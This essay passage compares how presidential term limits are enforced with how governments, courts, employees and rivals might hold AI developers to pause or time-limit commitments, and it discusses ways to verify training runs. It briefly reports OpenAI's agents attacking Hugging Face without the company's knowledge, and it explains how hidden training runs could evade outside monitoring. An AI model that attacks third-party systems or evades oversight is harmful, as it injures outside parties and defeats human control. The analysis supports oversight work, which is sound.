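A president also doesn't have to risk everything at once. Of the twelve presidents whose amendments failed because of resistance, four backed down fairly quickly, while the other eight pressed on, often by harassing and intimidating their opponents. A president who can suggest an idea and drop it with little loss has a smaller L, so he may try even when the odds are poor.

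### Protesters and judges

Versteeg and colleagues base their main conclusion about enforcement on those twelve cases, out of fifteen failed amendments. They suggest that people who want to protect a term limit should build a broad resistance movement instead of relying on judges, because courts usually helped the president and, by their count, only Colombia's ever halted an attempt.

Colombia's constitution limited presidents to a single term until Congress amended it in 2004, allowing Álvaro Uribe to run for a second. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment, reasoning that voters would still choose freely and other institutions could still check him. Near the end of his second term, Congress approved a referendum on whether he could run for a third.

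On 26 February 2010 the court struck down the referendum. By seven votes to two, the judges found procedural defects, which a government could perhaps have corrected in another attempt. By five to four, they also held that allowing a third term would change the constitution so deeply as to replace it, which only a constituent assembly could do. Some reports put Uribe's approval rating at 90 percent, but he accepted the ruling and left office.

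Dixon and Landau point to two conditions that made this possible. Uribe had not packed the court, and his coalition in Congress was fragmented. Several of his rivals in the coalition welcomed the ruling because it gave them a chance at the presidency.

Niger's judges had a stronger legal case than Colombia's, but they lost. Niger's constitution expressly prohibited any change to its two-term limit, whereas the Colombian judges relied on a doctrine of their own. President Mamadou Tandja, whose second term ended in December 2009, wanted a referendum that would give him three more years in office and allow a new constitution without a term limit. The Constitutional Court advised against the referendum in May and formally ruled it out in June.

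Tandja dissolved parliament, replaced the judges and began to rule by decree, using emergency powers that required parliament's approval. He came about as close as any president in the study to ignoring the constitution outright. The opposition boycotted the August referendum, and the government reported that 90 percent of votes were in favour. Unions and civil society groups protested, and foreign governments cut off aid. Soldiers removed him on 18 February 2010, eight days before the Colombian ruling.

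Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso since a coup in 1987. He removed a presidential term limit in 1997, accepted another in 2000, and argued successfully that the new one did not cover the years he had already served. By 2014 he needed another constitutional amendment to run again, and he seemed to have enough votes in parliament to avoid a referendum. But several prominent allies had broken with him in January to start their own party, and tens of thousands of people protested. On 30 October, the day parliament was due to vote, protesters set fire to its building. The army then forced Compaoré to resign, and voters chose a new president in 2015.

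In both African cases, the army finally forced the president out. Crowds can't remove a president themselves, but they can convince legislators and generals that he is no longer worth defending. Relying on soldiers is dangerous, though. The army took power again in Burkina Faso in 2022 and in Niger in 2023, this time from elected presidents who had not overstayed.

Versteeg and colleagues also don't report how many of the 25 successful amendments faced mass protest, so the figure of twelve doesn't show how often protest works. If eight of them did, protest stopped 12 of the 20 attempts that faced it. If all of them did, it stopped 12 of 37, or about a third. Cameroon's amendment is one that did. Riots broke out in 2008 while President Paul Biya was removing his term limit, and dozens of people died when he used force against the rioters. The amendment passed, and Biya is still president at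 93. In Burundi, protests and an attempted coup in 2015 failed to stop Pierre Nkurunziza from taking a third term, which the Constitutional Court had allowed.

The study undercounts the attempts that courts stopped when it names only Colombia. It also reports the Guatemalan ruling against Sandra Torres and a case from Guyana, where a private citizen challenged the two-term limit on behalf of a former president, Bharrat Jagdeo, and won in the domestic appeal court. In June 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court that hears Guyana's final appeals, reversed that decision and upheld the limit. Courts therefore stopped three attempts, but they were involved in about twelve successful ones (30 percent of 40), so judges still helped presidents far more often than they stopped them.

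A more serious problem is that courts may deter attempts that never enter the data. A president who expects independent judges to block him has little reason to try, so the courts that best protect a limit may never have to rule on it. Presidents try much less often in the strongest democracies, which is consistent with deterrence by courts. But those countries also have strong parties and a free press, and nobody has separated the effect of the courts from the rest. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay but never pursued it because he knew it would fail. The study rightly doesn't count his case as an attempt. It is good evidence of deterrence, but it doesn't show whether judges, voters or his own party deterred him.

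Judges can also protect the people who resist. When Bakili Muluzi of Malawi was trying to remove his term limit in 2002, he banned certain kinds of public gatherings. A judge struck down the ban as unconstitutional, and the opposition coalition kept growing.

### Senegal in 2024

The best evidence since 2018 that a court can stop a sitting president comes from Senegal. President Macky Sall's second term was due to end on 2 April 2024, and the country was to elect his successor on 25 February. On 3 February he called off the vote, citing a dispute over which candidates the Constitutional Council had allowed to run. Parliament moved the election to 15 December after security forces removed opposition members from the chamber. At least three people died in the protests that followed.

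On 15 February the Constitutional Council annulled the delay. In March it also rejected a proposed June date, because Sall's term would already have ended. Senegal voted on 24 March, and an opposition candidate, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, won.

Grothe and Vaughan credit both the council and civil society. *Holding the Line*, an article by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), goes further and argues that public opposition "stiffened the resolve" of the judges. That is plausible, but NDI, an American nonprofit that supports democracy abroad, has a reason to emphasise civil society's role. Since 2019 it has run a programme that helps civil society groups defend term limits.

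Senegal also had large protests before the 2012 election, yet the same council let Abdoulaye Wade run for a third term, so protest alone can't explain the ruling. Wade could plausibly argue that his first term didn't count under the newer constitution, while Sall had no comparable argument for staying past 2 April. Sall had already promised not to run again, so the judges weren't forcing out a president determined to stay.

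Rulings against long-serving leaders in Bolivia and Zambia are less impressive than they look, because judges in both countries let the leader run again while he was president and enforced the limit once he was a rival of the new president. Bolivia's ruling against Evo Morales came in 2023, after he had left office. Zambia's Constitutional Court let Edgar Lungu run again in 2021, reasoning that the 20 months he had served after his predecessor's death were not a full term. He lost, and in December 2024 the court held that he had used up both his terms after all and could not run in 2026.

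### Why a clear limit helps people act together

Most people who dislike an overstaying president would rather not face the police alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. He argues that democracy is stable only when officials have an interest in respecting its limits, which they do if they expect citizens to resist together.

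In an invented example, two large groups, say the unions and the churches, each lose 3 if the president stays. Each group also loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The table shows the result for one group.

| | The other group resists | The other group stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | −1 | −4 |
| Stay home | −3 | −3 |

If each group expects the other to resist, both resist and the president fails. If each expects the other to stay home, both stay home, although they would be better off resisting together. A group should resist if it thinks the chance that the other will join is more than one in three.

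A clear limit makes that expectation easier to form. A third term is easy to recognise, and everybody knows in advance when the president is due to leave, whereas people can argue for years about whether he has abused his powers. Unions and churches that agree on little else can see the violation at the same moment, and each knows that the other sees it. Versteeg and colleagues call an amendment attempt a "focal point" for this reason.

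A court ruling can shift expectations in favour of the president or his opponents. When Burundi's judges ruled for Nkurunziza, his supporters could describe the protests as an attack on a lawful candidate. Niger's judges could not make Tandja obey, but their ruling gave his opponents and foreign donors a shared reason to treat the referendum as illegal. Even a judgment that nobody can enforce may help people decide to act, so courts and protest should not be treated as alternatives.

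Dixon and Landau conclude that drafters should remove any ambiguity from the limit and specify a demanding procedure for changing it. Vague wording in effect leaves the decision to the courts, which Dixon and Landau don't trust in these situations. They also acknowledge that a constitution can't control most of the causes of a popular uprising.

The president can break up the resistance in two ways even when the limit is clear. The first is to pay off one group. If he gives the unions jobs and contracts worth 2.5, they lose only 0.5 by staying home, less than the 1 they would lose by resisting. The churches then can't succeed alone. Weingast's model includes asymmetries of this kind, which make it hard for citizens to coordinate without help. The second is to make resistance more dangerous. Once a group would lose more than 3 by resisting, neither group resists, however sure it is that the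 other will. Biya's use of force in Cameroon may have had this effect.

### Defections and outside pressure

A president who needs a constitutional amendment to stay in office has to keep his party united, which is harder when some of its members want to succeed him. Muluzi's first bill in Malawi fell three votes short of two-thirds in July 2002. Eight members of his party had campaigned against it, so it would have passed if three of them had supported it. He then proposed a milder bill allowing one extra term, but opposition parties that had backed the first bill had turned against him, and the second bill never left committee.

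Frederick Chiluba failed to get a third term in Zambia in 2001 even though, according to NDI, his party held 87 percent of the seats in parliament. Olusegun Obasanjo failed in Nigeria in 2006, when senators from his own party opposed him. NDI describes the legislators in Zambia, Nigeria and Malawi as choosing "constitutional fidelity over presidential loyalty". Self-interest explains much of this equally well, because ambitious politicians had waited years for a vacancy. In Malawi, even some businessmen joined the opposition, hoping to win more government contracts under a new president.

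The effects of protest and party revolt are hard to separate in these cases. Versteeg and colleagues present Malawi as a victory for popular resistance, while NDI credits the defectors in parliament. Both played a part, since the public campaign made it safer for legislators to rebel.

Joko Widodo of Indonesia was due to leave office in 2024, and Grothe and Vaughan report that power brokers in his governing coalition also blocked a third term. But they did not keep his family out of office. The Constitutional Court, whose chief justice was Widodo's brother-in-law, created an exception to the minimum age for candidates that allowed Widodo's son to run, and he became vice president.

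A president's party is least likely to stop him from overstaying when it exists mainly to serve him. Dixon and Landau observe that members of such parties often believe they will lose without him, so they encourage him to stay. A party with several plausible successors has less to fear from his departure.

Foreign governments can put pressure on a president who tries to overstay, but they have rarely decided the outcome alone. Norway and Britain were among the donors that objected in Malawi, where the opposition was already strong. The West African bloc ECOWAS suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze aid in late 2009, yet Tandja stayed in power until the coup. The United States and the European Union also criticised Nkurunziza, who stayed in office. NDI concludes that outside support works best when it strengthens a domestic opposition that has already mobilised,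 which fits these cases. Foreign pressure would presumably have less effect on a president who needs little aid.

### A ban that leaves a way back

Dixon and Landau want to change the president's incentives instead of relying on others to stop him. They propose banning only consecutive terms, so that a president has to leave after one or two terms but may run again later. About 15 percent of presidential and semi-presidential systems had such a rule in 2019. Dixon and Landau expect it to ease the "end game" problem and make presidents obey the limit more often, because a president who hopes to return has a reputation to protect.

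The decision rule can show how large this effect might be. Suppose failure would cost a president half of what success would bring, and ignore c. Under a lifetime ban, he should try to stay if his chance of success is better than one in three. Now suppose that leaving gives him a 40 percent chance of returning later, which he would lose if he tried to stay and failed. Leaving is then worth 0.4 × B, and he should try to stay only if his chance of success is above 60 percent. If he values a later return half as much as staying now, the threshold falls to about 47 percent. A temporary ban should therefore work better on a president of 50 than on one of 80, who would probably value a later return less.

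The political scientists Javier Corrales and Michael Penfold found that former presidents won about 40 percent of the Latin American elections they contested. Sitting presidents won between 83 and 90 percent of theirs from 1998 to 2006. This gap also supports a temporary ban, because a president who has to wait before running again loses most of his advantage. By then, voters have seen that the country can manage without him, and other politicians have had time to build a following.

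The best example is Ecuador. In 2015 Rafael Correa's allies in Congress voted to abolish term limits. After large street protests, he accepted that the change would start only after the 2017 election, so he could not run in it. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, won and soon turned against him. In 2018 Moreno held a referendum that restored the limit and barred Correa from returning to the presidency.

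Correa probably agreed to leave because he expected to return, as Dixon and Landau argue, although the protests may have left him little choice. But his successor then shut him out, which weakens their proposal. A successor has good reason to exclude the person most likely to replace him, and a president who remembers Correa will estimate his own chance of returning at well below 40 percent. The right to return would need protection against the successor as well as the incumbent.

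Dixon and Landau's other examples are mixed. Brazil, which bans only a third consecutive term, has had no serious attempt at evasion despite much political turmoil. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva left on time in 2010 and won the presidency again in 2022. Ricardo Martinelli of Panama also left on time, in 2014, but only after trying to amend the constitution and to create a new court chamber with judges he would appoint. Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia all banned consecutive terms when Hugo Chávez, Correa and Morales came to power, and all three presidents brought in new constitutions that allowed two terms in a row. Dixon and Landau reply that those constitutions had much wider aims. They also acknowledge that their examples are not a proper test of the theory, so their claim that bans on consecutive terms are obeyed more often is still a prediction.

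One objection to a temporary ban is that it encourages presidents to install placeholders. Russia had this kind of limit when Vladimir Putin handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev. A president who plans to return also has a motive to keep strong rivals from emerging in his party while he is away. The political scientist John Carey considers this a reason to make any ban permanent.

Dixon and Landau answer that placeholders usually fail, and that the rules can make them harder to use. The rules could bar a former president from other powerful offices, including the leadership of his party, until he may run again, and could make him wait two terms, as in Panama. Dixon and Landau see a strong but contestable case for temporarily barring his close relatives too, since Néstor Kirchner and his wife Cristina held Argentina's presidency for twelve years between them. But such a ban would fall mostly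 on women, who have often put their husbands' political careers before their own. Dixon and Landau would not extend it to political associates, because nobody can define that group precisely and a president who can't back a friendly successor has less reason to leave.

These rules would have stopped Putin from becoming prime minister in 2008, but they would not have stopped Medvedev from becoming president. They also weaken the incentive to leave office, which the proposal depends on, because the more a president has to give up during his years away, the more he stands to gain from trying to stay.

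## Who can enforce a time limit on AI

Courts and voters sometimes stop a president from overstaying. Nobody can use a treaty to hold an AI developer to a time limit, and voluntary promises are mostly unenforceable too. Governments have more power to enforce limits through statutes than they did two years ago, and California and the EU can now penalise developers for breaking certain safety rules. However, these rules cover publishing, reporting and managing risk, and none of them makes a developer stop training for a set time.

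### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must follow its published safety framework, but it can change the framework without anybody's approval if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". A weaker safeguard can therefore be in use before the public learns of it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute doesn't define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change is big enough to announce.

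SB 53 still gives some dated promises legal force. If a developer's framework says it will wait 60 days before using a new model for research, starting after 30 days has been illegal since 2026, unless the developer amended the framework first. A promise made only in an essay or an interview is not part of the framework. The statute also prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover a sincere promise that the company later dropped.

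Developers therefore choose which of their promises the state can enforce. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Forlini that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". This gives developers a reason to keep their rules vague. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of failing to assign risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them.

Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The Midas Project can publish a complaint but can't sue under the law. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents can't seek the penalties either, but they can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger or a breach. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same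 anyway. A judge can block the retaliation before trial, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments made to meet opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

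### The EU's penalties

The European Commission can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order changes. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

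The Commission can also impose the fine itself without first winning a court case, and the company can then challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

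The European Commission could not investigate or fine breaches of the duties for general-purpose AI models in the first year after those duties began, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

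### Enforcing promises with older laws

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI statute like these, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an anonymous source's account that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told its customers with what it did.

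The FTC has enforced company promises this way before. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 by accepting a formal order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. A first breach usually leads only to an order, and the large penalty comes if the company breaks the order. The FTC must also show that the misleading claim mattered to consumers. That is easy for a privacy promise, but someone who pays for a chatbot to write emails may not care whether its developer paused training for six weeks. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, is even harder to accuse of deception.

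California took a similar route when it sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice used the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53's penalty section. Nuisance law lets a judge order a company to remove a danger, and Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state wants an order to stop the risky activities as well as money. Such an order could restrict OpenAI's testing more than any penalty under SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

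The state filed its suit about four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. By contrast, Senegal's Constitutional Council annulled the 2024 election delay in only 12 days, while the president's term still had weeks to run. If a developer broke a 14-day wait on the first day, the wait would probably be over before a judge had read the complaint. A court could still punish the breach afterwards, but it would be too late to enforce the wait.

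#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private person can enforce a laboratory's founding promises. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the mission he had funded. In May 2026 a jury rejected the $150 billion suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises, because one of its defences was that Musk had waited too long to sue, which could succeed even if it had broken them. As a donor, Musk could claim that OpenAI had misused his money, but most people who believed its founding statements gave it nothing and would have had no case. He also owned a rival, xAI, by then, so the suit is weak evidence about what a disinterested critic could achieve.

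California's attorney general got more from OpenAI by negotiating, because he supervises charities and OpenAI needed to settle with him before it could restructure. After investigating for a year and a half, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI had agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. The safety promise is vague, and about a year later the same office sued OpenAI for neglecting safety.

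### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most capable models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add |
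|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission to release a model, which it is now free to do. If officials did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a time limit, since the regulator could slow the growth of capabilities directly. It would also let a company sue a developer whose AI agents had attacked the company's systems, without waiting for an attorney general.

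Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which gives opponents time to seek a postponement like those in Colorado and the EU. Developers' support doesn't guarantee that a law will pass. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in November even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

### Agreements between governments

No court could rule on violations of a treaty capping training compute unless the governments agreed to let it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during a case over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. The court ruled against it in 1986, and the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China doesn't accept the court's general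 jurisdiction either, and it can also veto Security Council resolutions.

National courts are little help in holding their own government to a treaty. When President Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether he had that power. Judges could still punish a company for exceeding a treaty's compute cap if the country had written the cap into its own law, but only as long as the government kept that law and chose to enforce it.

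Governments keep such an agreement mostly because they fear what the other side will do if they break it. The United States and China each suspended export controls in 2025 because the other did. The threat of retaliation failed in 1961, when the Soviet Union decided that resuming nuclear tests was worth it even if the United States resumed its own.

### Voters

Although voters can't remove the head of an AI company, they can replace the legislators who regulate it. Members of Congress seemed to have voters in mind on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The House had passed the bill with the ban in May. Senators had first tied the ban to federal broadband money and discussed cutting it to five years, but governors and attorneys general of both parties objected.

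The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some senators had been willing to accept a version of the ban until the compromise collapsed. The vote still mattered, because California enacted SB 53 less than three months later and the House version would have stopped the state from enforcing it. The ban's supporters then turned to the courts, much as Evo Morales turned to Bolivia's judges after losing a referendum. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

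AI was a campaign issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. But groups that campaigned for safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly, and Transformer considers strong federal legislation much more likely as a result.

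None of these campaign issues was about a date or a pause. A president's third term is a simple fact that a whole country can vote on, but voters would weigh a developer's broken deadline against other issues, such as the price of electricity. Elections also come too rarely to enforce a commitment that lasts for weeks. For both reasons, voters are more useful for getting a limit into law than for enforcing it.

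### Employees, investors and rivals

Some presidents don't try to overstay because they might fail. But nobody can stop a developer from breaking a voluntary promise, so its chance of success, p in the earlier decision rule, is close to 1. The developer then gains from breaking its promise whenever the benefit outweighs the fines and the loss of staff, customers and reputation.

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $2.3 billion in six weeks. If a six-week pause would cost it 1 percent of that, or $23 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation would not deter it from skipping the pause. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue, or $600 million, would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above about 4 percent. Where the law provides no penalty, the deterrent has to come from people the company depends on.

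#### Employees

AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other work, so their employers have reason to listen to them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published a promise not to develop AI for weapons. When it dropped that promise in February 2025, employees did not protest on a comparable scale.

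OpenAI's employees showed how much power staff can have in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had overruled a board that was supposed to check management and that existed partly to put the mission ahead of the company's commercial interests. Many employees also owned shares in the company, and a pause could reduce their value.

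In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and it now has 1,171.

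The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and they did not promise to strike or resign if their employer broke a commitment. Several are in charge themselves, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter is hardly a case of workers holding managers to account. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave the best argument for the letter in a comment, where he said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". This is close to Weingast's account of how citizens come to resist a president together. Researchers who privately want a slower pace now know how many colleagues in other companies agree. But they lack the clear line that a term limit gives citizens, because the letter doesn't specify what a company would have to do to provoke a response.

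#### Investors

Shareholders have more legal rights than the public but less reason to use them to enforce a time limit. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. They would have to pay for a case that might lower the value of their investment if they won.

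Investors can also sue over false statements that inflated the share price. This might discourage a listed company from falsely claiming to be pausing. It wouldn't stop a company from openly ending its pause, especially if the shares go up.

#### Rivals

Competitors are well placed to notice a broken promise, and in the United States they can sue over false advertising that costs them business. But a rival's most natural response is to drop its own restraint, as the escape clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed. The threat of that response could deter a developer that values its rivals' restraint more than its own head start. If it doesn't, one broken promise can lead companies across the industry to drop their restraint, and the first to do so no longer stands out.

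### Promises that lapse

Presidents have tried to evade term limits 60 times since 2000, and none of the attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution. A president needs soldiers, judges and tax officials to keep obeying him after his original term ends, and a court ruling or a constitutional amendment gives them a reason to. An AI developer's right to train models doesn't depend on its promises. If it breaks one, its staff can keep working and its customers' contracts are still valid, so it doesn't need a legal excuse.

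In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

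No amendment, ruling or public decision marked the end of this promise. The four years don't run out until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counts toward the total. The 20 percent also refers to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it has now. OpenAI has reported that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. On those figures, a fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity, so the longer OpenAI waited, the smaller the share of its capacity it needed to keep the promise. The share could be higher than 2 percent, because "secured" may also have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

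xAI missed a deadline even more plainly. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The date passed in May without one, which the Midas Project pointed out, and xAI published the framework in August. A president who stayed three months past his term without an explanation would cause a constitutional crisis, but xAI got some unfavourable press.

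#### Scoring compliance

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight safety commitments those companies had made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. They used a detailed list of criteria and only information the companies had made public. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

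A company can score zero without having broken its word, because it may have good security but keep the details secret, which is sometimes sensible. The scores also cover only this set of commitments, which doesn't include OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, so a company can score well overall and still fail to deliver its most expensive promise.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. SB 53 holds a company to what its framework contains, so a weak framework leaves the state with little to enforce.

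Neither study gives a compliance rate for commitments with dates, the closest equivalent to the figures for presidents. Someone could compile one from company announcements, but companies publicise the deadlines they meet and seldom mention the ones they miss. Researchers who look for presidents' failed attempts to overstay face the same difficulty.

### What outsiders can see

The public can see whether a president is still in office the day after his term ends. A training run is harder to observe, because from outside the data centre it looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips. If Anthropic announced in January that it had begun pretraining its next model, outsiders would need access to the company's computers or staff to be sure that no run had started earlier.

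How visible a training run is from a distance depends on its size. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, of which a large training run might use 40 percent. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 29,000 chips about 100 days. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Operations | Rule with this threshold | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
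|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | SB 53 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a 40-megawatt data centre, but they are much less likely to detect 290 chips, which use about as much power as a large supermarket. Stricter caps are therefore harder to check, so a regulator's job gets harder each time it lowers a cap to offset better algorithms.

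Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, and that the developer keep records of how it trained that model. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to check the records. Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

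In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods are meant to overlap, so that if a country defeats one check, another might still expose it. They conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against someone trying to cheat.

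Training may also have become harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, a pattern that a device on the network could recognise. In reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on the results, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers. A rule against new pretraining runs would therefore be easier to check than one against all improvement of existing models.

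Even the developer may not know everything that happens on its own machines. The California Department of Justice notes that OpenAI, by its own account, did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. The department also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord might see more, but only if their contracts give them access to internal systems.

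A six-month moratorium agreed now could end before the monitoring devices were ready, so governments would have to rely on visits to known data centres, chip sales records and employees willing to report a hidden run. SB 53's protection for risk staff would help in California if the run broke the developer's own framework or created a serious danger. It would not cover an engineer outside the risk teams who noticed that thousands of chips were busy when they should have been idle, though the state's general whistleblower law might.
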